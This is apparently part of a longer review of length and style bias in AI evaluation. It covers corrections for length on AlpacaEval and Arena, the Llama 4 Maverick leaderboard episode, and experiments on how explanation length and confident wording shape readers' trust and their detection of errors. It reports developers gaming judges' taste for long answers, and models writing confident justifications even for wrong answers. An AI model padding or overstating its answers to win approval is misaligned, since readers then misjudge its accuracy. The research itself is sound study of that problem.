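To correct the win rate, they set the length term to zero and recalculate it, without shortening or rewriting any answers. The result predicts how the judge would have voted if the answers had been the same length and the other two terms had stayed the same.

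Suppose a model wins 60% of its comparisons. The log-odds are ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405. If the regression attributes 0.3 of this to length, 0.105 remains, which corresponds to a win rate of about 52.6%. The model still beats the baseline, but about three quarters of its ten-point lead has gone. (AlpacaEval makes this calculation for every instruction and averages the results.)

The correction made the instructions about detail matter much less:

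| Win rate (%) | Concise | Ordinary | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, uncorrected | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, corrected | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1, uncorrected | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1, corrected | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

Correcting for length also changed the rankings. The score of a June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2%, and the model gained 20 places. An open model based on Mistral, whose answers were longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places. Open models trained with RLHF fell the most, which fits the suspicion that their developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward long answers.

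Length corrections can be exploited too. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to length, and the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalising large values of φ lowered it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

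Correcting AlpacaEval for length raised its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, an increase that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena's own scores weren't corrected for length at the time, so the closer match suggests only that GPT-4 Turbo's judgments favored long answers more than Arena's voters did, though the voters may have favored them too.

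### Style control on Arena

They did, according to LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group that then ran Arena. LMSYS added four measurements to the Bradley–Terry formula: the length of each answer and its numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text. Each measurement enters as a proportional difference:

(A − B) / (A + B)

The difference in length divided by the combined length is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. LMSYS then put the four differences on a common scale and estimated how much each one affected the votes.

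Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If two models are otherwise equal, the one whose answers are longer by one unit on the common scale wins about 56% of votes. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the coefficient for lists more than tripled, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

| Rank in August 2024 | Uncorrected | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
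|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, both small models, had been level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell well behind it after the correction. Claude 3 Opus gained mostly from the correction for formatting, so its plain layout had probably lost it votes. LMSYS also says Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but it stayed sixth overall and moved only from fourth to third on difficult prompts.

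### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. A different version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was already second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed the difference, because the public model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers of the leaderboard version.

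Meta had disclosed this, but only in fine print, according to a report in The Verge that Tsai quotes in *LLaMA Gaming AI Benchmarks*. Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Arena still said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference", in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduces. Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to add the public version and announced changes to its rules. A Meta spokesperson described the entry as "a chat optimized version we experimented with that also performs well on LM Arena", in a statement to TechCrunch that AI News quotes.

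With style control switched on, the experimental version dropped from second to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The public version ranked much lower, below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models. The drop to fifth is the better evidence about length and formatting because it comes from the same answers and votes. The public version wrote different answers, which may have been worse in other ways.

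Tone probably also helped the experimental version of Maverick. Arena later added emoji counts and tone to its style control, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to classify each answer from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With these controls, the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok-3 lost places, while Claude 3.7 gained. This kind of enthusiasm is closer to stylistic inflation than to padding, since a gushing answer can be short.

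Arena's current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a company that wants a score listed before release to confirm in writing that the public model will be identical. If the public model differs, Arena removes it until it can be tested again. Companies may still test several unreleased variants privately, so they can choose the one voters like best.

### Useful detail and the correction for length

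Correcting for length may also lower the scores of answers that are long because they are thorough, which is the same objection raised against taking length out of a reward model. LMSYS concedes this limit of its observational analysis, giving the example of a worked explanation that makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. If voters reward the explanation, the regression may attribute their preference to length.

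The launch date example from the first section shows how this could happen. "The product cannot launch before 23 June" has seven words, and the version with both premises has 17. A voter has good reason to prefer the longer version. But the proportional difference in length is 0.42, the same as between a 700-word answer and one that pads the same content to 1,700 words, so style control makes the same deduction in both cases.

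Arena's method partly answers this objection because it uses one length coefficient for all models, so it deducts only the average effect of a given amount of extra length. A model whose long answers are unusually informative should win more often than their length predicts, which raises its score. A model that pads its answers should win less often than predicted, which lowers it. This works less well for AlpacaEval, which estimates φ separately for each model. If a model wins mainly on the instructions where it has more to say, its estimated φ will count part of that advantage as an effect of length.

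A length-corrected score is useful for checking whether a model's rank depends on length, but it does not measure how good the model's answers would be without the padding.

### Judges and leaderboards in 2026

*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested model judges on pairs of answers of different lengths. In some pairs, the longer answer had been padded with filler. In others, the shorter answer had been cut off, so the longer one was more complete. All the judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the cut-off pairs. In the filler pairs, Llama and two judges labelled Pro and Flash favoured the longer answer by 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where zero is neutral, while Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter one (−0.12) and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). The paper concludes that Claude and GPT-4o penalise filler, but −0.04 looks more like indifference. It recommends testing the particular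 judge you intend to use, which seems right, especially since GPT-4o was already two years old when the paper appeared.

Model judges have biases besides length. Arena (2026) found that they prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. Human voters also favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena found these two biases in votes collected during ordinary chats, and added terms for them to its formula in May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

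Arena's text leaderboard now shows style-controlled scores by default, according to LLM Reference (2026), which tracks the rankings. Arena also publishes the uncorrected scores. For models that search the web, however, Arena made uncorrected scores the default in August 2025, because style affected votes on those models differently.

Arena also uses its old votes to train a reward model. Its AutoEval system uses that model to generate votes on new chatbots until enough people have voted. Arena reports a correlation above 0.98 between the resulting rankings and those from live votes. A reward model that matches voters this closely may well have learned their preference for longer answers, so automatic votes still need a correction for length.

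In July 2026 Arena began to measure errors directly. It argues that rewarding style is fine, but that the real worry is a stylish answer whose presentation hides mistakes. For a sample of battles, Arena extracts the individual claims from each answer, and automated search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins. An optional version of the leaderboard gives these results a weight of 25% and human votes the other 75%. About 87% of the claims in ordinary text battles were true. Factual accuracy had only a weak positive correlation with human preference, and most of the models that voters liked best lost points as accuracy was given more weight.

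This is a more direct test of whether voters miss errors than a word count is. It doesn't measure padding, because repeating a point or adding empty sentences leaves the average unchanged. It also covers only claims that can be checked on the web, and an answer's Arena score never drops for making too few of them, so the 63-word answer about the launch date would lose nothing for leaving out the six weeks.

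## Longer explanations and readers' confidence

Arena's voters compare two answers to the same prompt, but most chatbot users get only one answer and have to decide how much to believe it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether a longer explanation makes people believe an answer more. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025.

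The researchers recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States and gave each of them 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some participants got multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that runs from high school to professional level, with answers from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others got trivia questions with answers from GPT-4o mini.

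In the first experiment, 122 people read the explanations the models wrote by default. In the second, 179 people read explanations in nine styles, which combined three lengths with three levels of expressed certainty ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am not sure"). Each question appeared in every style about equally often, so readers could not tell from the length or wording whether an answer was right. The model also chose its answer before writing any explanation, so a longer explanation did not mean a better answer.

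### One question at three lengths

One of the questions describes a 1.5 kg cart that hits a stationary 0.5 kg cart and sticks to it. Immediately afterwards, do the carts have the same velocity, kinetic energy, mass or momentum? The answer is velocity, because they are now moving as one object. GPT-3.5 got this right, and its three "I am sure" explanations went roughly like this:

| Version | Explanation, paraphrased | Words in the original | Median words (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2, GPT-4o mini) |
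|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Velocity describes speed and direction. The carts stick together, so their final velocity is the same. This is due to conservation of momentum, since no other object is involved. Their masses differ, so their kinetic energies and momenta will too. | 138 | 115, 64, 95 |
| Short | Velocity is conserved in collisions, so the carts' final velocities will be the same. | 32 | 34, 24, 24 |
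| Bare | I am sure of this answer. | 8 | 9 overall |

The long version has plenty of padding. It states its conclusion four times in slightly different words and brings in conservation of momentum, which determines how fast the joined carts move but isn't the reason they move together. But it also gives the correct reason, that the carts stick together, and grounds for rejecting two of the other options.

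The short version has neither, and its one reason is false. Collisions conserve total momentum, but the velocity of each cart changes. GPT-3.5 was told to use as few words as possible, and it produced a different, worse argument instead of a trimmed copy of the long one. A physics teacher would have good reason to trust the long version more.

### Calibration error and AUC

Steyvers and colleagues used two measures of how good people's confidence was. *Calibration error* is the gap between how confident people are and how often the answers are right. To calculate it, the researchers sorted the ratings into bands by confidence and took a weighted average of the gaps:

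calibration error = sum over bands of (share of ratings in the band) × |average confidence − share of answers that were right|

Suppose a reader estimates the chance that each of ten answers is correct. They give five answers a 90% chance, and three of those are right. They give the other five a 60% chance, and two are right. Their confidence exceeds their accuracy by 30 percentage points in the first group and 20 in the second, so the calibration error, which is the average gap, is 0.25.

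*AUC* (area under the curve) measures *discrimination*, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The example has 25 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher rating in 9 pairs, the two tie in 12, and the wrong answer has the higher rating in 4, so the AUC is (9 + 6) / 25, or 0.60.

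If this reader cut every rating by 25 points, the calibration error would fall to 0.05 and the AUC would stay at 0.60. They would have a much better idea of how often the model is right, but would be no better at telling which answers to reject.

The people who read default explanations did about as well as this imaginary reader:

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model's own confidence | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
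| Calibration error, readers of default explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Calibration error, readers when wording matched the model's confidence | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| AUC, model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC, readers of default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUC, readers when wording matched the model's confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

For multiple-choice questions, the model's own confidence was the probability it assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia, the researchers showed GPT-4o mini its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability of "true". For both kinds of question, the model's probabilities contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, but people got very little of it from the explanations.

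The calibration figures are a little unfair to readers because the researchers chose questions to cover the full range of model confidence, which made the set harder than usual. GPT-4o mini answered 85% of 5,000 trivia questions correctly, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. Someone who knew from experience that the model was right 85% of the time would have looked badly overconfident here. This problem doesn't apply to PaLM 2, which scored about 50% on both the full test and the sample. The choice of questions also doesn't explain the low AUC, because having equally high expectations for every question wouldn't change the order of anyone's ratings.

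### Higher confidence, same discrimination

In the second experiment, people were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident in bare statements. The paper reports Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real difference and no difference, of 25 for long explanations against short ones and above 100 for short explanations against bare statements. These factors measure the strength of the evidence, and even a small effect can have a large Bayes factor.

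Readers were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations than with bare statements. Mean AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 favours no difference by about four to one. Readers of a bare statement have only the question and their own knowledge to judge it by, so the reasons in the long explanations do not seem to have helped readers spot wrong answers.

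The experiment's design made those reasons unlikely to help. The researchers told the models to explain why they were sure or unsure, regardless of the probability they had assigned to the answer. Wrong answers therefore came with confident arguments as often as right ones did, which probably explains why both AUCs are lower than in the first experiment. Some explanations also undermined the answer. GPT-3.5's short "not sure" explanation for the carts begins with velocity and ends with momentum as the correct answer.

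Most participants also couldn't judge the content. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave their own answer after seeing the model's and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer would have been right in 39%. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% were hardly better than the rest at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones (0.600 against 0.579 with GPT-3.5). The finding applies to readers who cannot check an explanation themselves, and a specialist might have done better.

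Steyvers and colleagues suspect that their participants read superficially and treated length as a sign of accuracy. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) offers some support for this, concluding that people probably don't read explanations in detail when a task is easy and the AI confirms what they already thought. But Steyvers's participants may also have read the long explanations properly and found the extra reasons convincing. Content varied along with length in that experiment, so it can't show how much of the added confidence was due to padding. The experiment by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins is still better evidence on that question, because they lengthened explanations with superfluous wording.

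It can also be reasonable to treat length as a sign of accuracy. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on legal questions, models that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. But the extra length was mostly headings, background and undisputed points. GPT-5.5 had the second-highest score with answers of about 990 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, the wordiest model, averaged about 2,320.

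### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The certainty wording strongly affected people's confidence, which rose when the wording changed from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" and again when it changed to "sure", with Bayes factors above 100 at each step. Steyvers and colleagues therefore asked what would happen if a model wrote "I am sure" only when it assigned a high probability to its answer.

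They tested this by reusing ratings from the second experiment, not by recruiting new readers. They kept the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence and discarded the others. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" matched answers with a probability of up to 65%, "somewhat sure" matched 65% to 75%, and "sure" matched anything higher. Among the remaining ratings, AUC was 0.69, compared with 0.59 for default explanations. Gains were similar for PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini.

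The researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on these same ratings, which inflates the figures. But the improvement held when they averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, with an AUC of 0.65 and a calibration error of 0.20. In another experiment, with 81 people, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrote their default explanations to sound either more sure or less sure. The reasoning stayed largely the same in the cart example, so this is a cleaner test of wording. After the same kind of filtering, AUC was 0.68 and 0.69.

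The filtering didn't account for length, so it doesn't show whether an honest "I am not sure" works as well at the start of a long explanation as it does alone. People were better able to tell when to doubt the model, but the filtering didn't help them answer the questions.

Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why a model with a fair sense of its own uncertainty would write such confident explanations, but they tested neither. RLHF may have taught models to write the detailed, assured explanations that raters prefer. Or, once a model has given an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that defends it.

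These models are old, and newer ones can often give a usable numerical estimate of their own confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored models by the average squared difference between their stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), and two models did better than the human tester. Newer models were not always better calibrated, and Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. A developer today could probably match a model's wording to its confidence without access to its internal probabilities, but the benchmark didn't test how readers would interpret that wording.

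### Route advice in Japanese

Maehigashi and Yamada (2025), in *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance*, studied a decision with no correct answer. Participants chose a route with a recommendation from an AI. In the first experiment, they trusted the AI more and accepted its recommendation more often when the recommendation came with an explanation, but explanations of 100 and 300 Japanese characters showed no significant difference in effect.

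The second experiment added explanations of 50 and 1,000 characters. People accepted the advice more often with 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50, but acceptance did not differ among 100, 300 and 1,000. Length had no effect on how much people said they trusted the AI.

The apparent conflict with the American results comes from the different lengths tested. By the researchers' conversion, 100 Japanese characters correspond to about 50 English words, so their four explanations were equivalent to roughly 25, 50, 150 and 500 words. Steyvers's short explanations had medians of 24 to 34 words and the long ones 64 to 115. Both studies found an effect when an explanation grew from about 25 words to around 100 or 150. The Japanese study also tested 500 words, and found no sign that people were more easily persuaded by them than by 50.

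Maehigashi and Yamada interpret this as a threshold at around 100 characters. A gradual rise that levels off would fit equally well, because the differences they report are between the 50-character version and the two longest. As with Steyvers, longer explanations had room for more reasons, so this too is evidence about length rather than wordiness. The study included no wrong routes, so it can't measure overreliance (accepting a model's answer when it is wrong).

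Two medical studies are consistent with an effect of length that levels off as answers get longer. In *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria*, assessors rated answers about hip replacement, and a doubling of the word count was associated with 16 times the odds of a higher accuracy rating (95% confidence interval 7 to 39). These answers were short, averaging 62 words for GPT-4 and 78 for GPT-4o. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* tested longer answers about spinal surgery, averaging between 294 and 462 words depending on the model. Experts' accuracy ratings had no correlation with length (0.02), and their quality ratings were slightly lower for longer answers (−0.24). Neither study controlled the answers' content, so the longer hip answers may simply have been better.

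### Experiments with newer models

No one seems to have directly repeated Steyvers's length comparison with 2026 models yet. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) did vary length, but to test how well people detect errors, which is the subject of the next section. Other recent experiments help separate the effect of extra words from that of extra content.

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's response, and deliberately varied how much detail the response contained. Detailed responses had at least two facts, two citations and two statistics, while plainer ones had one fact, one citation and at most one statistic. In the paper's regression, the added detail multiplied the odds that people changed sides by about 2.4. Giving more weight to detailed answers did people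 no harm in this setting, because the AI was always right about the facts. People's factual judgements went from 63% correct to 80% correct after they read the responses.

Wu and colleagues also varied the tone. Compared with hesitant wording, a plain statement moved people's beliefs 5.8 points further towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale, and emphatic wording ("undoubtedly") moved them 3.4 points further. Emphasis, which can be a form of stylistic inflation, was apparently less persuasive here than a plain statement. This is compatible with Steyvers's finding that "sure" beats "somewhat sure", because Wu's plain statements, unlike "somewhat sure", didn't mention certainty.

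*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) argues against adjusting for length in the analysis to separate words from content, because giving a reason makes an explanation longer. The paper therefore does not adjust its main results for length, though differences in word count did not predict whether people in its experiment chose the more sustainable option. The same objection applies to length-corrected leaderboards. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) had the same difficulty because its personalised answers were 21 words longer than the others.

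The closest thing to a 2026 replication is by Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high school graduates hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in early 2025. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong. Groups of 25 saw the answer alone or with one of four kinds of explanation:

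| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

The full reasoning and its summary are nearly the same explanation at two lengths, although a summary always loses some content. People accepted more answers with the longer version, as Steyvers's results would suggest. But the increase was mainly in right answers, so people were slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they saw the longer version. Palod and colleagues conclude that full reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is correct, but their participants accepted wrong answers no more often with full reasoning than with no explanation. Each percentage is based on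 about 100 judgements, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

If the full reasoning did help, it may be because R1 wrote it before choosing an answer. Steyvers's models wrote their explanations afterwards, on request, and those explanations could support a wrong answer as neatly as a right one. Raw reasoning can contain errors that readers can see. When participants found the reasoning unhelpful, they accepted only 36% of the answers, and most of the answers in those cases were wrong.

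## Finding errors in machine-written arguments

People can have good reasons to be confident in an explanation, so their confidence ratings are only indirect evidence that long prose hides bad reasoning. A more direct test is to show them a faulty explanation and see whether they notice the error.

### Fifteen puzzles at different lengths

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, by Natalie Friedman and six colleagues at the software company SAP, applied this test to explanations of different lengths. Twenty-four professionals, mostly in the US and UK, each judged 15 answers by GPT-5. The questions came from a modified version of the Watson-Glaser test, which employers use to assess critical thinking. Eight answers were right. In the other seven, the researchers put an error in the conclusion but left the reasoning before it unchanged.

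One question begins with a statement that freedom of speech is an important right in modern society, and that a country which dictates opinions by law is not a democracy. Does this assume that freedom of speech has not always been an important part of democracy? GPT-5 reasoned that the statement is only about the present, so it could be true whatever happened in the past, and correctly concluded that the assumption isn't necessary. A faulty answer of this kind would give the same reasoning but conclude, "Yes, the assumption is necessary".

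GPT-5 took about 140 words over this, and gave its conclusion twice in almost the same words. The reasoning fits into 20: "The statement concerns only the present, so it could be true whatever happened in the past. The assumption isn't necessary." But the researchers did not vary the padding, or even the length. GPT-5's answers happened to run from 42 to 150 words, with a median of 70, and the researchers sorted them into thirds. Their statistical model gave these estimates of how often people judged an answer correctly:

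| Correct judgements (95% interval) | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 wrong | 24.5% (12.7–42.2) | 54.2% (36.2–71.3) | 30.7% (16.9–49.1) |
| GPT-5 right | 71.5% (53.3–84.7) | 81.1% (72.2–87.6) | 79.5% (54.2–92.7) |

Length made little difference when GPT-5 was right. When it was wrong, people caught the error about twice as often in medium-length answers as in short or long ones. The paper does not test these differences separately, but its intervals imply that the odds of catching an error were about 3.6 times as high for medium answers as for short ones (95% interval roughly 1.2 to 11) and about 2.7 times as high as for long ones (0.9 to 7.8). The difference between medium and long answers could be due to chance.

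Even these wide intervals are probably too narrow, because the model accounted for differences in difficulty between questions but not for differences in skill between people, each of whom made 15 judgements. The study also used only seven wrong answers, each to a different question, split among three lengths. One or two easy questions in the middle group could have produced the whole pattern, and recruiting more people would not solve that. The researchers recommend a better experiment that would present the same content at several lengths.

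The results suggest that people often miss errors in plain view. Each faulty conclusion contradicted the reasoning directly above it, and some participants noticed. One wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". But participants missed most of the errors even in the short answers, which had little text to hide them.

### Wrong answers that contradict themselves

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found similar contradictions in chatbot-written text. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some responses contained only an answer, while others added an explanation of up to 180 words, links to sources, or both. ChatGPT wrote all the explanations. The researchers asked it why the right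 answer was right and, separately, why the wrong answer was right.

| People who gave the same answer as Theta | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Theta wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Readers rated Theta's justifications about equally when it was wrong (an average of 5.51 out of 7) and when it was right (5.52). The comparison was between answers with and without an explanation, so it can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the extra words.

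Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer. One response included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its own figures, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, make the share just under half. People agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory responses, compared with 83.3% of the other wrong responses that had explanations. Without an explanation, they agreed with wrong answers about 73% of the time, so the contradictions roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of explaining.

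Kim and colleagues did not plant these contradictions, and three questions are too few to rule out other reasons for the difference. But their result agrees with *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), which reports that people found deceptive AI explanations less credible when the conclusion did not follow from the reasons.

If visible contradictions make readers more cautious, prose that hides contradictions should make them less cautious, though Kim's experiment did not test this. The idea is plausible because readers of the Brazil response had only to compare two numbers in one paragraph, and a page about Brazil's cities between those numbers would make the comparison harder. Kim and colleagues also expect contradictions to have little effect in responses that are long, complex or technical. However, the SAP experiment gives the idea little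 support. All its faulty answers also contained contradictions, and people were no better at catching them in short answers than in long ones.

### When a step is missing

When an argument is missing a premise, readers don't have two conflicting claims to compare, as they do with a contradiction. In *Critical or Compliant*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice missing premises, so their experiment is the closest to the launch date answer with the six weeks left out. They recruited 800 Americans through Amazon's crowd-work site. Each person saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, then a model's reasoning and verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable.

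Some of the explanations were sound. In others, the researchers had removed a step that the verdict depended on and edited the text to hide the gap. They had also made versions with two contradictory steps, and versions with an invented detail that was in neither the picture nor the description. They then asked each person whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

| Reported an error | Overall | Verdict matched the benchmark | Verdict did not match |
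|---|---|---|---|
| Sound explanation | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

The benchmark is a published set of moral situations, with labels that reflect what most annotators thought. When an explanation's verdict contradicted the label, people reported errors more often, even if the explanation was sound. They seem to have taken a conclusion they disliked as a sign of bad reasoning. Allowing for these false alarms, a missing step raised the rate of reported errors by about 24 percentage points, and a contradiction or an invented detail raised it by more than 50.

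Some of the people who failed to report a missing step may have been reading sensibly, since ordinary arguments, including the plain launch date answer, leave out what the audience will fill in. Park and colleagues acknowledge that readers may have thought some of the missing steps too obvious to mention. The experiment also didn't directly test the effect of padding, because the researchers shortened the text by removing a step and added no filler. We don't know whether filler would have lowered the 39% further.

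Park and colleagues tested something close to stylistic inflation. They reworded the explanations to sound hesitant ("perhaps", "might") or confident ("definitely", "it is evident that"), changing the length by only a token or two. People reported errors in 50.4% of the hesitant versions, 47.0% of the originals and 40.5% of the confident versions. These averages seem to include the sound explanations, since the average for faulty ones alone would be about 58%. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report any error, without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

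Models have trouble with missing steps too. When Park and colleagues asked a model judge the same general question they had asked people, it caught 31% of the missing steps. When they defined the three kinds of error for it, it caught 79%. In both cases it wrongly flagged 20% of the sound explanations. When they told it to look specifically for a missing premise, it caught 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations. People might also find more missing steps if they knew to look for them, but Park and colleagues didn't test this.

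The paper also argues that missing steps are the most common fault in explanations that models write normally. The evidence for this is weaker because it relies on automatic judging. The judge reported errors in 23% of GPT-5.2's explanations, but it had also reported errors in 20% of explanations known to be sound.

### The same steps in a different layout

If prose can hide a faulty step, setting out the steps more clearly should help people find it. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 125 American undergraduates. Each student checked ten worked solutions to school arithmetic problems. Nine of the solutions contained an error, and the students had to say which step was wrong.

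One group read the solutions as ordinary text. Another saw the steps as a diagram, with quantities in boxes and operations as lines between them. A third stepped through highlighted text, and a fourth stepped through simplified computer code. Students with ordinary text identified the faulty step 66.1% of the time, compared with 85.2% for the diagram and about 80% for the other two formats. The diagram group was more accurate without taking longer. Its students averaged 58 seconds per problem and those with ordinary text averaged 65, a difference that was not statistically significant.

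The students also judged whether each solution was right, and scored 73.5% with text and 85.6% with the diagram. Those scores are harder to interpret, because calling every solution wrong would have scored 90%. The paper's statistics also contain at least one mistake, since the overall test result is exactly the same for accuracy, finding the faulty step and time. But the separate comparison between text and diagram for finding the step gives a p-value below 0.001.

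This is good evidence that presentation affects whether people find an error in reasoning they are able to check. It isn't evidence about padding, because every format had the same reasoning steps. The new formats also included a summary of the problem and colour-coded quantities, so the layout of the steps may not explain all of the improvement.

### Arguments for and against an answer

Most participants in the exam-problem experiment by Palod and colleagues, described in the previous section, couldn't check the steps for themselves. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The paper's main measure is *false trust*, the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

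false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

False trust was 47.3% among people who saw only the answer, 43.9% among those who also saw an argument for it, 43.6% with a summary of the model's reasoning, 41.9% with the full reasoning, and 40.9% with arguments on both sides. According to the paper's introduction, full reasoning and explanations written afterwards increased false trust compared with no explanation, but by the paper's own measure every kind of explanation reduced it.

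The argument for the answer led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong, but acceptance of right answers rose more, so a smaller share of the accepted answers was wrong.

In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw arguments on both sides accepted right answers 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and so did people who saw the full reasoning. Without an explanation, the gap was 6 points. The first two groups were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the paper also concludes that only arguments on both sides improved this ability. People who saw both sides were more sceptical of all the answers, which is useful if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

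The paper's example suggests why seeing both sides might make people sceptical of everything. The AI solves an integral correctly, and the case against its answer lists mistakes that somebody could make, such as forgetting to halve a result, without showing that the AI made any of them. A reader who can't do the integral can't tell this from a real objection.

People who saw both sides accepted wrong answers 7 percentage points less often than people who saw no explanation. But the groups were small, and the margin of error on that difference is at least 14 points in either direction, so it is uncertain whether seeing both sides made people more sceptical.

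The participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes 83% of the time for the arguments in favour, but only 56.5% of the time for the full reasoning. The AI had at least produced the full reasoning before answering, whereas a different model wrote the arguments in favour after seeing the answer. People were apparently judging how clear the argument was, which told them little about how the AI had reached its answer.

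### Persuasive style when people have the facts

There is also evidence that an inflated style does little harm to decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a certain level. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction and a table of facts about the person. A quarter saw only these, and the rest also saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written plainly, persuasively, or in "a propaganda and logical fallacies style".

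The propaganda was obvious, with one example describing a 28-year-old manager "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph". The three kinds of explanation had fairly similar average word counts, so the experiment mainly varied style rather than length. But the content also varied, because the propaganda added bad arguments.

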